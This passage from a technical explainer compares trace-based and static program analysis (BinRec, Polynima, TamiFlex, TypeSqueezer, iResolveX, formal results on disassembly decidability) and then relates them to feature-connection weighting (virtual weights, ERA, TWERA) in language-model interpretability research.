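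Bonfante and colleagues think such cases are uncommon among packers. In their earlier experiments on 600 malware samples, fewer than 2% interacted with the system in the middle waves, but the samples came from only six families.

A dynamic tool can also miss code that did run, if the code ran somewhere the tool does not monitor. Many tools detect packing by watching for memory that a program writes and then executes. *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (2025) points out that these tools struggle with malware that decrypts its payload into a new process or onto the hard drive. The paper identified packed data in about 24% of the programs that an existing dataset had labelled as unpacked, and a manual check suggested that a dynamic detector had missed many of them. The tracer that Bonfante and colleagues built follows new processes so that it does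 not miss code that runs in them.

### BinRec: a new program from merged traces

A disassembly is useful to an analyst even if parts are missing. In 2020, *BinRec*, by Altinay, Nash and colleagues, used traces to build a working replacement for a program without using its source code. The replacement can include security checks or optimisations that the original lacked. It has to behave like the original on every input, including inputs that nobody traced, so proof that the recovered code exists is not enough.

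BinRec runs the original program in an emulator and translates each executed instruction into the intermediate language of the LLVM compiler framework. It also records where each branch went. Unlike IterDisasm, it does not follow untaken branches, so everything it recovers has actually run. Engineers can trace the program on many inputs, and BinRec merges the results by two rules:

- The merged program contains every basic block that appears in at least one trace.
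- Each branch may go to any target that it reached in at least one trace.

The merged program handles more than the recorded runs. For example, a program might have ten two-way branches in a row, with the paths rejoining after each branch. If one trace takes the left side every time and another takes the right, together they contain every block and every edge, so the merged program can follow all 1,024 possible paths. Each block still computes what it did in the original, and each branch still tests the same condition, so if the translation is correct, the merged program behaves like the original on any input whose path uses only recorded edges.

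It is hard to know in advance which inputs meet this condition. Altinay and colleagues found that the control flow of the Perl interpreter depends on how its command-line arguments are aligned in memory, so two runs on the same script can take different branches. They varied the memory layout during tracing to record more of these paths, but say users are unlikely to know all such hidden inputs.

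### Four responses to a control-flow miss

A control-flow miss occurs when execution of the recovered program leads to code that no trace reached. Suppose BinRec rebuilds the toy program from traces that contain only `view` and `save`. It replaces the indirect call with a lookup in a list that pairs each recorded target address with its recovered code. On a tagged file, the program computes the address of `repair`, finds no match in the list, and calls a miss handler. Engineers can choose among four responses to a miss.

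| Response | What happens on the tagged file | Same behaviour as the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Log and stop | The program records the missing address and ends | No, but the failure is visible |
| Fall back | The program jumps to `repair` in the original code | Yes |
| Lift the new path | BinRec adds the start of `repair` to the next version; meanwhile the program stops or falls back | Only if it falls back, or once later versions contain the path |
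| Remove the handler | The program may run the wrong function | No, and the failure may go unnoticed |

Only falling back to the original machine code preserves the program's behaviour on an input that causes a miss. The handler copies the emulated processor state into the real registers and continues in the original code, much as a program optimised by BOLT makes the original indirect call when no promoted target matches. Incomplete traces therefore do not change what the program computes. However, the original code lacks any security checks the engineers added to the recovered version.

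The fallback also works only if the recovered program detects that it needs code the trace didn't record. This detection can fail with self-modifying code, which BinRec does not support. If the original program would overwrite a recorded block in a later run, the recovered program could find the block's address in its list and execute the old version without calling the handler.

Stopping is the better response when an unrecorded target is likely to be an attack. Attackers often take over a program by overwriting an address it is about to jump to, and a program that accepts only recorded targets blocks most such jumps. In an unoptimised build of the Perl interpreter, the median indirect branch had 5 recorded targets, while BinCFI, a static tool that permits jumps to any address-taken function, allowed 2,101. But a program restricted to recorded targets also stops when a rare legitimate input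 leads to an unrecorded one, so the recovered toy program would stop on every tagged file.

Removing the handler allows further optimisation, because the compiler can then assume that the recorded targets are the only ones. Altinay and colleagues suggest removing it when the traces are known to cover everything needed. Without the handler, a target's absence from the traces becomes an exclusion claim, namely that the program never jumps to that target. If the claim is wrong, the program jumps to one of the recorded targets instead, and the toy program might call `save` on a damaged file.

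### Coverage and incremental lifting

Altinay and colleagues tested BinRec on SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of benchmark programs. BinRec recovered all the integer programs, and the recovered versions produced correct output in the tests. On average, programs recovered from unoptimised binaries took 0.98 times as long to run as the originals, and those recovered from optimised binaries took 1.29 times as long.

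Tracing more inputs increased coverage faster for some programs than for others. For the compiler GCC and the Go-playing program gobmk, each new input ran code that earlier inputs had not. For the compression program bzip2, every input ran nearly the same code, so a few traces might be enough.

In the incremental-lifting experiment, Altinay and colleagues rebuilt bzip2 from the benchmark's training inputs, then ran the result on its five reference files, which include images, source code and a web page. They had to lift additional code before the recovered program could process all five. Each cycle of tracing and rebuilding took about 140 seconds, and a single file could require several cycles. Even when coverage is high, a single unrecorded edge is enough to cause a miss.

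### Polynima: static recovery first

BinRec is slow partly because it traces whole runs in an emulator. *Polynima* (Parzefall, Deshpande and colleagues, 2024) starts instead with an ordinary static disassembler and uses dynamic analysis to fill the gaps. An optional tracer records the targets of indirect calls and jumps, and Polynima adds them to the control-flow graph. On the SPEC programs, the whole process took a geometric mean of about 7 minutes, compared with 38 hours for BinRec.

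Polynima also handles programs with several threads, which run parts of the program at the same time. The order in which threads take turns can change between runs, so even extensive tracing may miss some paths.

When a program rebuilt by Polynima reaches an unknown address, it saves the address and stops. Polynima then explores the original code statically from that address, adds everything it finds to the graph, and compiles a new version. Parzefall and colleagues call this additive lifting. BinRec's incremental lifting goes only as far as the next conditional branch, because its new trace begins in the middle of the program, without the memory contents a normal run would have set up, and could crash if it went further. Static exploration does not have this problem and can add many untaken branches at once. In the same bzip2 test, Polynima had to rebuild the program for only two of the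 five reference files.

Polynima's rebuilt programs took 1.23 times as long to run as the originals on average. This average covers unoptimised and optimised binaries from two sets of multithreaded benchmarks. For the optimised binaries in one set, Phoenix, the average was 1.56 times.

Additive lifting repairs the next version of the program, but the run that caused the miss still ends early. The recovered program fails safely on that input but does not behave like the original.

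An optimisation in Polynima carries a different risk. Library routines sometimes call back into a program, as `sort` calls `compare` in the toy program. Polynima normally prepares every function for such calls, which makes the program larger and slower. The optimisation removes this preparation from functions that no library routine called during the traced runs. If every traced file contained a single record, `sort` would never call `compare`, so Polynima would remove the preparation from `compare`, even though `sort` would call it for any file with two records. Parzefall and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisation relies on inputs with comprehensive coverage, and they keep it optional.

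### Translating on demand or translating everything

BinRec's fallback needs a processor that can run the original machine code, so it is not available when engineers move a program to a different type of processor, such as from Intel's x86-64 to AArch64. One solution is to keep a translator available while the program runs. *Deterministic Fully-Static Whole-Binary Translation without Heuristics* (2026) gives the example of Apple's Rosetta II, which translates some of a program in advance and the rest when execution first reaches it. A miss then delays the program but does not stop it.

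Two translators from 2026 translate the whole program before it runs, without using traces. Elevator considers every way of reading each byte in an x86-64 program: as data, as the start of an instruction or as part of one. It produces a separate AArch64 translation for each feasible reading and discards only those that lead to abnormal termination. *No Bit Left Behind* (2026) also treats every byte offset as a possible branch target. When the translated program computes an address, it looks up the matching translation in a table.

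These methods over-approximate the program's code instead of under-approximating it as a trace does. In the unpacked toy program, they would translate `repair` even if it had never run, so a tagged file would cause no miss. They would also translate many byte sequences that are not code. If the translations are correct, they preserve the program's behaviour on all inputs, as long as its code does not change while it runs. In the packed version, `repair` does not exist until the stub decrypts it, so a translation made from the file alone cannot contain it.

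## TamiFlex and TypeSqueezer: recorded call targets inside a static analysis

BinRec rebuilds a program only from code that ran, so it needs a miss handler for everything else. A recording can also supply just the facts that a static analysis cannot work out from the code, such as the targets of certain calls. TamiFlex uses recordings this way for Java programs, and TypeSqueezer does so for binaries. If a target never appeared in the recording, TamiFlex leaves it out of the call graph, while TypeSqueezer keeps it if its arguments fit the call.

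### Java methods called by name

A compiled Java program keeps the names of its classes and methods, which makes it easier to analyse than a binary. The main obstacle is reflection, a feature that lets a program look up a class or method by name while it runs. A Java version of the toy program might take the names of its handlers from a configuration file:

```
name = config.get(file.type)       # "view", "save" or "repair"
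method = Handlers.getMethod(name)
method.invoke(file)
```

A static analyser can find the call to `invoke`, but the target's name is in a file whose format the analyser cannot read. DaCapo, a widely used set of 14 Java benchmark programs, starts each one this way.

*Taming Reflection (Extended Version)* (Bodden, Sewe and colleagues, 2010) describes two ways to handle such calls without a recording. The analyser can assume that `invoke` might call any method, which is sound but produces a call graph so large that it is probably useless. Or it can ignore the call, as the call-graph builder Spark did by default, and miss everything the call leads to. The analyser may not even have the target's code, because Java programs can download or generate classes while running.

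### From a log to a call graph

TamiFlex takes the missing targets from a log. The whole method has five steps.

1. Log the reflective calls. An agent attached to the Java virtual machine adds logging code to four library methods that load classes, create objects or call methods by name. Each log entry contains the target, the calling method and, if available, the line number. The agent also saves every class that the program loads, including generated ones.
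2. Run the program again, on the same and other inputs, until no new entries appear.
3. Add the logged targets to the static call graph. At each reflective call, a modified version of Spark looks up the entries for that method and line, and adds an edge to each target.
4. Analyse the whole program. Spark treats the logged targets like any other code and follows the calls they contain, whether or not those calls took place in a recorded run.
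5. Insert checks. Where a reflective call has no log entry, the analyst can have TamiFlex insert code that prints a warning or stops the program.

In fop, a document-formatting benchmark, one log entry records that the method `iterate` called `startFOP` at line 41. This entry connects the benchmark's starting code to the document formatter, and Spark can find the formatter's ordinary calls by analyzing the code.

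The agent logs a call only if it succeeds. Programs sometimes look up a class just to check whether it exists, and an entry for a class that does not exist would interfere with the static analysis.

### Soundness with respect to the recorded runs

The conference version, *Taming reflection* (2011), describes the results as "sound at least with respect to a set of recorded program runs". For a call graph, this means that the graph contains an edge for every call that took place in those runs. A plain list of the recorded calls would also meet this condition, but TamiFlex's graph covers more than such a list. If Spark handles the rest of the program soundly, the graph is also correct for any new run that meets two conditions:

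- Every reflective call in the run is in the log.
- The run loads only classes whose code the agent saved.

Such a run can still take a path that no recorded run took. Suppose the log for the Java toy program contains `view` and `save` but not `repair`. The graph then includes everything `view` and `save` could do with any file, as long as the agent saved the classes involved, but it omits `repair`. If `repair` is the only method that deletes files, an analyst using this graph would wrongly conclude that the program never deletes a file.

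The second condition matters because Java loads most classes only when it needs them. If the code refers to a class that no recorded run loaded, TamiFlex has no copy of it, and the static analysis uses a placeholder whose methods are empty. For the benchmark eclipse, the analysis used 765 placeholders after a run on the small input and 554 after a run on the default input.

The checks are meant to reveal when a run breaks the first condition. The 2010 version, however, adds them only to reflective calls that have no entry in the log. The toy program's call to `invoke` already has two entries, so it would get no check, and a call to `repair` would go unnoticed. The 2011 paper describes checks that warn about any reflective call the analysis did not account for. These warnings still come only when the call happens, which may be long after someone has relied on the analysis.

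### DaCapo and interactive applications

Bodden and colleagues tested the guarantee by recording every call in the benchmarks with a separate tool, which made the benchmarks run between 124 and 8,587 times slower. They then looked for recorded calls missing from the static graphs and discovered a mistake in their own changes to Spark. After fixing it, they found the graphs sound in this sense for 12 of the 14 benchmarks. The other two had built-in timeouts that kept them from running normally at such low speed.

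The TamiFlex paper also measures how much the log depends on the input. The table gives the number of places in the code that made a reflective call during a recorded run.

| Benchmark | Small input | Default input | Large input |
|---|---|---|---|
| eclipse | 212 | 351 | 351 |
| jython | 41 | 50 | 50 |
| fop | 142 | 130 | None available |
| avrora | 18 | 18 | 12 |
| xalan | 54 | 54 | 54 |

For most benchmarks, the number hardly changes. But a log recorded from eclipse on the small input lacks at least 139 of the call sites that the default input reaches. A larger input does not always help either. For fop, the small input produces a PDF file and the default input produces a PostScript file, so the two runs use different code.

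Repeating a run on the same input can also add entries. This happened with three benchmarks, all multithreaded. One of them, tradesoap, produced 3,104 entries in its first run on the default input and 10 more in a later run.

In the 2011 tests on DaCapo, the inserted checks issued no warnings, and the paper says the approach "appears complete" there. Benchmarks are a favourable case because each has only a few fixed inputs, so an analyst can record nearly every run that anyone will want to analyse. Bodden and colleagues noted in 2010 that further experiments would be needed to show that the method works as well where many more runs matter.

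Large interactive applications are harder because users can do things that nobody recorded. The 2011 paper reports that TamiFlex significantly improved static analysis coverage of these applications, but it does not call the results complete. The added code is still useful for finding bugs, but the analysis cannot rule out behaviors in such applications.

### TypeSqueezer: bounds from both sides of a call

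TypeSqueezer is a tool for control-flow integrity, a defence that checks the target of each indirect call before the call happens and blocks targets that are not on a list. The shorter the list, the fewer functions an attacker can misuse. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *TypeSqueezer*, tested it on 21 programs. The address-taken rule allowed an average of 145 targets per indirect call in these programs. (All averages for TypeSqueezer are geometric means over the programs.)

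Comparing numbers of arguments can shorten the list of possible call targets, since a call that passes two arguments should not reach a function that takes four. An analysis has to infer these numbers from compiled code, and register use provides evidence. On the systems that Lin and colleagues studied, a program passes the first six integer or pointer arguments in fixed registers.

- At a call site, the analyser counts the argument registers that the program sets before the call. Some may contain leftover temporary values, so the count is an upper bound.
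- In a function, the analyser counts the argument registers that the function reads before writing to them. The function may ignore some of its arguments, so the count is a lower bound.

With only these bounds, a call site that sets all six registers could call any function.

A recorded call supplies the missing link. TypeSqueezer assumes that in normal operation a call site and the function it calls agree on the number of arguments. It therefore puts every call site and function connected by recorded calls into one group, and gives all members the same lower bound L and upper bound U:

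L = max l(f)

U = min u(c)

Here l(f) is the static lower bound for a function f in the group, and u(c) is the static upper bound for a call site c.

Lin and colleagues give an example from the Go-playing program gobmk. One call site sets four registers, so it passes between 0 and 4 arguments. One function reads three registers, so it takes between 3 and 6 arguments, and a second reads four, so it takes between 4 and 6. The recording shows that the site called both functions, and 4 is the only number in all three ranges. The source code confirms that the first function has a fourth parameter. The function never uses it, so an analyser could not have discovered it from that function's instructions alone.

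TypeSqueezer treats argument width the same way. In the GCC compiler, one call site passes 64-bit values to a function that reads only 32 bits of each. The static range for the call site is 0 to 64 bits, and the recorded call narrows it to between 32 and 64.

Two other sources of evidence narrow the lists a little. Some address-taken functions are also called directly, and those calls give an upper bound without any recording. The tool also checks the values in the argument registers during the recorded runs, and infers that an argument is a pointer if it contains a valid memory address.

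| Method | Average targets, all indirect calls | Average targets, calls that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Address-taken rule | 145.17 | 145.17 |
| Best earlier static method tested | 100.04 | 100.76 |
| TypeSqueezer | 76.82 | 65.02 |

Most of the improvement on the static method comes from grouping, which alone reduces the average from 100.04 to 83.89.

Lin and colleagues fuzzed each benchmark program for about 100 hours, but the recorded runs covered an average of only 48% of the indirect call sites and 34% of the address-taken functions. The benefit depends heavily on this coverage. For the web server Nginx, the runs covered 74% of the sites and 81% of the functions, and the average number of targets fell from 531 to 202. For the speech recogniser sphinx3, the runs reached no indirect calls and the target lists stayed the same.

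### What an unobserved call can do to a bound

If the recording of gobmk had not included the call to the function that reads four registers, the group would have a range of 3 to 4 arguments instead of exactly 4. The call site would gain some unnecessary targets but lose no correct ones. A missing call makes the result less precise but not wrong, because the static bounds hold on every input and a recorded call only shows which of them apply to the same signature.

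This reasoning fails if the two sides of a call don't match, which C allows. Suppose site A passes four arguments, site B passes two, and both call `note`, which reads only one, in the recorded runs. TypeSqueezer would put A and B in the same group and give both an upper bound of two. On an unrecorded input, A might call `merge`, which reads three arguments. The static bound of four would have allowed this call, but the new bound of two blocks it. If the recording had included the call to `merge`, the group would have had a lower bound of three and an upper bound of two, a contradiction that would have exposed the problem.

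Lin and colleagues found no such errors when they compared the inferred numbers and widths with the source code of the SPEC benchmarks. They also recorded calls on inputs they had not used to build TypeSqueezer's lists, and the lists allowed every call. These results cover only the inputs tested, so they make it likely that mismatched calls are rare in programs like these but do not rule them out.

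Inferring pointers from recorded values is riskier because it generalises directly from the recorded runs. An argument might contain an address in every recorded run and an ordinary number on some other input. If both appear in the runs, TypeSqueezer cautiously classifies the argument as a number. If only addresses appear, it may block a legitimate call to a function that takes a number. Lin and colleagues therefore added a fallback. When a call fails only this test, the protected program looks for signs of an attack and lets the call proceed if it finds none. The fallback does not apply to calls that violate the bounds on argument count or width.

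### iResolveX: shorter lists and lost targets

Both tools rely on a static analysis that misses nothing except what the recording is supposed to fill in. *iResolveX* (Santra, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this holds for indirect calls in binaries. Its tool produces a list of targets in three stages.

1. A conservative analysis tracks which function addresses could reach each indirect call. To keep this manageable, it divides memory into blocks and does not distinguish between locations within a block.
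2. A neural network scores how well the arguments at each call site fit each listed function. It learns this from direct calls, whose targets are already known.
3. Another static analysis searches backwards from the call for function addresses. If it finds the listed function, it raises the score by 0.1, and otherwise it lowers the score by 0.1.

The tool removes targets that score below a threshold. Santra and colleagues evaluated it on 14 programs, each compiled at four optimisation levels. Recall in the table is the share of the targets recorded in test runs that also appear in the list, averaged over call sites.

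| Stages used | Average targets per call | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative analysis | 195.9 | 98.2% |
| With the neural network | 158.3 | 98.2% |
| With the backward search as well | 109.2 | 97.8% |

The lists become 44% shorter and recall falls by an average of 0.4 percentage points, though for the Perl interpreter at one optimisation level it fell from 100% to 95%. A stricter threshold removes far more targets. With settings chosen to balance recall against the number of false targets, the average list for programs compiled at O2 shrank from 116 targets to 4, but recall across all the programs fell to 83%.

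The first stage is meant to be sound, but its recall on the caching program memcached was between 70% and 92%, so its lists were incomplete.

High recall, however, doesn't prove that a list is complete. If the third stage removed `repair` from the toy program's list and no test run had called it, the measured recall would still be 100%. Santra and colleagues acknowledge that recall measured against recorded runs tends to be too high. They also chose each program's threshold using a random 30% of its recorded calls, which favours targets that ordinary runs use.

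The tools that most analysts use do much worse. On the nine SPEC programs, average recall was 16% for IDA and 12% for Ghidra. A slow mode of angr that emulates the program reached 31%, but it timed out on GCC.

### Which kinds of disassembly are decidable

Whether an incomplete list matters depends on its purpose. Engel, Verbeek and Ravindran (2024) make this precise in *On The Decidability Of Disassembling Binaries* with five theorems, which they proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Each theorem shows, for one use of disassembly, that there is a disassembler that works correctly on every binary meeting certain assumptions. To be correct, the assembly program it produces must behave exactly like the binary and have the properties that the use requires.

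In three of the theorems, the disassembler also needs an oracle, a source of information that it does not have to compute itself. The reachability oracle lists the addresses of instructions that the program might execute. The indirection oracle lists pairs of addresses where the program might go directly from the first to the second.

| Use | Assumptions about the binary | Oracle | Properties of the output |
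|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | It does not modify its own code | None | It can run, and overlapping instructions agree on their bytes |
| Verification | It does not modify its own code | Reachability | It comes with a list that includes every reachable address |
| Model checking and symbolic execution | It does not modify its own code | Indirection | It comes with a control-flow graph that includes every possible transfer |
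| Changing instructions in place | It does not modify its code, read its code as data, or jump into the middle of an instruction | None | Changing one instruction does not alter the meaning of the others |
| Moving code and decompilation | As for changing instructions in place, and it works at any memory address | Indirection | It has a complete control-flow graph, and whole sections can move |

Debugging needs no oracle because the disassembler can decode an instruction at every address, whether or not the program reaches it. The translator Elevator works without traces for a similar reason. None of the theorems covers the packed toy program, which writes its own code while it runs.

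An oracle must be an over-approximation. Engel and colleagues define a reachability oracle as a set ω that satisfies

reachable(β) ⊆ ω

|ω| ≤ p

for a binary β, wherever in memory the system loads it and whatever external functions it uses. The number p limits the size of the set, and a smaller p means a more precise oracle. Without this limit, it would be trivial to build one: simply list every address. In the same way, a list of all pairs of addresses is a valid but useless indirection oracle.

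A precise oracle is difficult to obtain even from a compiler. The compiler can identify the instructions it generated for the program to execute, but an error such as a stack overflow can send the program to an unintended address. It also cannot always determine where an indirect call or a return will go.

### When a trace log can serve as an oracle

Engel and colleagues mention that a dynamic analysis tool might provide an indirection oracle, which by their definition must include every transfer the program can make. A trace log includes only the transfers that occurred during the recorded runs, so it meets this definition only if those runs covered every possible transfer.

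For the indirect call in the toy program, a log containing `view` and `save` therefore fails, while the static list of `view`, `save`, `repair` and `compare` qualifies. An analyst who can't run every possible input needs another way to show that the log is complete, and that usually requires static analysis.

The same condition applies to TamiFlex's log. The call graph is sound for all inputs if the log contains every reflective call the program can make and the agent has saved every class. Repeated runs that add no new entries are evidence that the log is complete, but not proof, because all ten runs of a benchmark on the same input might miss a configuration that leads to another class.

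### Two kinds of intersection

An analyst with two lists of possible targets may want to keep only the targets on both. Engel and colleagues prove that any two of their disassemblers can be merged this way without losing soundness. The merged disassembler keeps only the instructions and data on which both outputs agree, and its list of reachable addresses is at most as long as the shorter of the two original lists.

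If S₁ and S₂ both contain everything in R, then so does S₁ ∩ S₂, which means that taking the intersection removes only things that cannot happen.

Traces T₁ and T₂ both lie inside R, so their intersection does too, but every item removed by intersecting them is real. Suppose a second static analysis of the toy program lists the functions that take one argument, including an unrelated one called `close`. Suppose also that one trace comes from an ordinary office and another from a data-recovery firm.

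| | First set | Second set | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static lists | `view`, `save`, `repair`, `compare` | `view`, `save`, `repair`, `close` | `view`, `save`, `repair` |
| Traces | `view`, `save` | `view`, `repair` | `view` |

The intersection of the static lists is exactly right. The intersection of the traces omits `save` and `repair`, although the program called both. To find out what a program can do, an analyst should take the union of the traces, which here gives all three handlers. Adding a trace never shrinks the union or enlarges the intersection.

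The intersection of the traces contains the calls that took place in every recorded run. Researchers who pool the attribution graphs of many prompts often use a rule between intersection and union, keeping the parts that appear in at least a certain share of the graphs.

TypeSqueezer computes its bounds by intersecting static ranges for the number of arguments. This is safe if the members of the group have the same signature, because each range contains the true number and so their overlap does too. By contrast, removing every unrecorded target from a sound static list S leaves only the set of recorded targets T, because S ∩ T = T whenever T ⊆ S.

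Intersecting nearly complete lists of call targets loses more real targets with each list added. If two lists each miss 2% of the real targets, and they miss different ones, their intersection misses 4%.

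## Anthropic's global weights: feature connections weighted by joint activity

A static list of call targets is useful because it excludes most functions. The closest counterpart in a language model is a graph of the fixed connections between its features, which an analyst can compute from the weights alone. But almost every possible connection in this graph has some strength, so the graph excludes very little. Researchers at Anthropic therefore rank the connections by how strongly the two features each one joins are active together on recorded text.

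### Splitting an edge into a fixed part and a changing part

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why it is useful to have connections that stay the same across inputs. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one prompt. That prompt doesn't show whether a feature for English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fails to. If an ordinary MLP lies between the two features, the weights don't give a simple answer either, because the MLP is nonlinear and so the influence of one feature on the other changes with the input.

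Replacing the MLPs with transcoders solves this problem. Let d_i be the direction in which feature i writes to the residual stream, and e_j the direction along which a later feature j reads from it. If the residual stream at j's layer is x, then

input to j = e_j · x + b_j

where b_j is a constant. The stream x is the sum of everything that earlier parts of the model have written to it, including the output of the MLP that i's transcoder imitates. That output is approximately the sum of a_i d_i over all features in the transcoder, where a_i is the activation of feature i. Multiplying out gives the contribution of feature i to feature j:

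a_i × (d_i · e_j)

The activation a_i depends on the input, but d_i · e_j does not. Normalisation rescales the stream before j reads it, by an amount that varies between prompts. This rescaling applies equally to everything j reads at that position, so it does not change which direct contributions are largest.

Dunefsky and colleagues tried to work out what randomly chosen features in the small language model GPT-2 respond to. They could use activations and fixed connections, but could not read the texts that activated the features. In one case, the connections led back to features for semicolons, surnames, years and opening brackets. They guessed that the feature was active on semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and reading the texts confirmed it.

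Another guess was too general. One feature had connections from earlier features for "caught", "captured" and "catch", so Dunefsky and colleagues expected it to respond to past-tense synonyms of "catch". The texts that activated it most contained only "caught", always as a participle. In the original model, the feature's activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced all the preceding MLPs, the activations were 16.5 and 9.0. The transcoders had mostly failed to reproduce the distinction between these uses, so an analyst could not have recovered it from their weights.

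### Virtual weights in a cross-layer transcoder

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder has a separate write direction for each layer it writes to, and feature j reads only what feature i has written before j's layer. The virtual weight from i to j is therefore

V_ij = (Σ d_i^ℓ) · e_j

where the sum runs over the layers ℓ from i's own layer up to the one just before j's.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions. Feature i reads at layer 3 and writes (1, 0) at layer 3, (0.5, 1) at layer 4 and (2, 2) at layer 5. Feature j reads at layer 5 along (0.4, −0.1), before the layer 5 write is added, so only the first two writes count. They add up to (1.5, 1), and the virtual weight is 1.5 × 0.4 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

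Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of path by which feature i can affect feature j, one of which is the residual stream.

| Path | Route | What varies with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-direct | Feature i writes to the residual stream, and j reads from it at the same position | The activation of i |
| Attention-direct | Attention heads carry what i wrote, often to a later position, where j reads it | The activation of i and the attention patterns |
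| Indirect | Feature i affects other features, which affect j | The activation of i, the attention patterns and which other features are active |

The virtual weight describes only the residual-direct path, while an edge in an attribution graph also includes the attention-direct one.

Attention paths also have a fixed part, since each attention head transforms what it carries using a fixed matrix. Dunefsky and colleagues used this to study how GPT-2 completes prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They traced one prompt and found that one attention head carried information about the first year to an MLP near the end of the model. They then computed the fixed connections through that head. The strongest came from features that respond to two-digit numbers, although only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are such numbers. These connections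 exist on every prompt, but whether the model uses them depends on where the head attends.

To include attention in a global graph, an analyst would need a set of weights for every head and an explanation of where each head attends. Even that would leave out paths that pass through several heads in turn.

### Why the static graph excludes so little

The virtual weight between two features is zero only if the write direction of one is perpendicular to the read direction of the other. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and a transcoder can have millions of features. Two random directions of length 1 in such a space typically have a small inner product, around 0.03. But the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model has 10 million features, which form about 50 trillion pairs, so some pairs will have large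 weights by chance.

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) explains that superposition forces a model to have interference weights. When features share a small space, the connections between them must share it too, so a connection that the model needs creates others that worsen its predictions or at least do not help them. Anthropic studied attribution graphs of single prompts mainly to avoid these weights.

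Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a feature that promotes the names of games. Some of its strongest virtual weights sensibly connect it to a similar feature and to one for ultimate frisbee, but many others connect it to unrelated concepts.

Ameisen and colleagues also examined all the connections of 1,000 features and checked which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. They take this as a sign of interference but not as proof, because the text may have lacked the tokens on which the model uses those connections. If the tokens were independent draws, the 3/n limit for a pair chosen in advance would be at most one joint activation per 50 million tokens, or 20 per billion. The true limit is looser, because tokens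 from the same document are not independent and they checked a very large number of pairs.

The static graph does rule out a few effects. A feature has no direct effect on one that reads at the same layer or earlier, whatever the input. A tiny virtual weight also limits the residual-direct effect. For example, if V_ij is 0.001 and the activation of i never exceeds 50, the contribution is at most 0.05 before normalisation. But someone has to establish that bound on the activation, and the limit doesn't cover paths through attention or other features.

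Olah and colleagues point out that interference weights are real connections in the model and may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Such an input could activate two features together that are never active together on ordinary text. Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when studying a model's alignment, but say they are not fully convinced.

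### ERA and TWERA

To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a statistic from recorded text. The simpler version is expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed. On a single token, the residual-direct contribution of i to j is a_i V_ij. ERA counts this contribution only when j is active and averages over all tokens, including those where the contribution is zero:

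ERA_ij = E[1(a_j > 0) a_i] × V_ij

Here E is the average over the recorded tokens, and 1(a_j > 0) equals 1 if j is active and 0 otherwise. The virtual weight is the same on every token, so it can stay outside the average.

ERA gives a token the same weight whether j is barely active or strongly active. Features often respond to unrelated things when they are only weakly active, so Ameisen and colleagues introduced a second version, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

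TWERA_ij = (E[a_j a_i] / E[a_j]) × V_ij

The fraction is the average activation of i, with each token weighted by the activation of j. If j is active on only a few tokens but i is always strongly active on them, TWERA is high while ERA is low.

When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of the game-name feature by TWERA, the similar feature and the frisbee feature stayed near the top, and many of the unrelated concepts dropped out.

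### What one more token can change

An example with invented numbers shows how much the ranking depends on the text. Feature i has a virtual weight of 0.3 to feature j and 5 to feature k. An analyst first records four tokens and later adds a fifth.

| Token | a_i | a_j | a_k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (added later) | 2 | 0 | 3 |

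Features i and j are both active on one of the first four tokens. The average of a_j a_i is 2/4 = 0.5 and the average of a_j is also 2/4 = 0.5, so TWERA for the connection to j is (0.5 / 0.5) × 0.3 = 0.3. Features i and k are never active together, so the average of a_k a_i is zero, and TWERA for the connection to k is also zero despite the large virtual weight.

On the fifth token, i and k are both active. The average of a_k a_i is now 6/5 = 1.2, the same as the average of a_k, so TWERA is (1.2 / 1.2) × 5 = 5.

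| Connection | Virtual weight | ERA, 4 tokens | TWERA, 4 tokens | ERA, 5 tokens | TWERA, 5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i to j | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| i to k | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

One token has moved the connection to k from the bottom of the ranking to the top. An analyst who had seen only the first four tokens might have dismissed the connection as interference.

gprof, by contrast, keeps a direct call that never happened, with a count of zero. TWERA merges the static and dynamic evidence into one number, and a zero could mean that the virtual weight is zero or that the features were never active together. Ameisen and colleagues show the virtual weight beside each TWERA value in their plot, which helps, but a connection has to rank highly by TWERA to appear there. An analyst who wants to know what could happen on other inputs should also list the largest virtual weights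 whose features were never active together.

TWERA can also hide a connection that the recorded text contains. Suppose k is active at strength 3 on 1,000 tokens, and i is active at strength 2 on only one of them. The weighted average of a_i is then 0.002, and TWERA is 0.01, far below the 0.3 for j. Yet on that one token, i contributes 2 × 5 = 10 to k, while it never contributes more than 0.6 to j. gprof has a similar problem when it averages over fast and slow calls to the same function.

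A nonzero TWERA value shows that the two features were active together at least once in the recorded text, and that one contributed directly to the other in the replacement model. Showing that the original model uses the connection still requires an intervention. The value is an average over a particular collection of text, so its size may be quite different for another collection, such as code or conversations in another language. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism.

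### Inhibition and tiny weights

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that TWERA handles inhibition badly. The more reliably one feature suppresses another, the less often the two are active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, features for familiar people and things suppress features that lead the model to say it can't answer. If the suppression always worked, the two groups would never be active together and TWERA would be zero, even though the connection affects whether the model answers.

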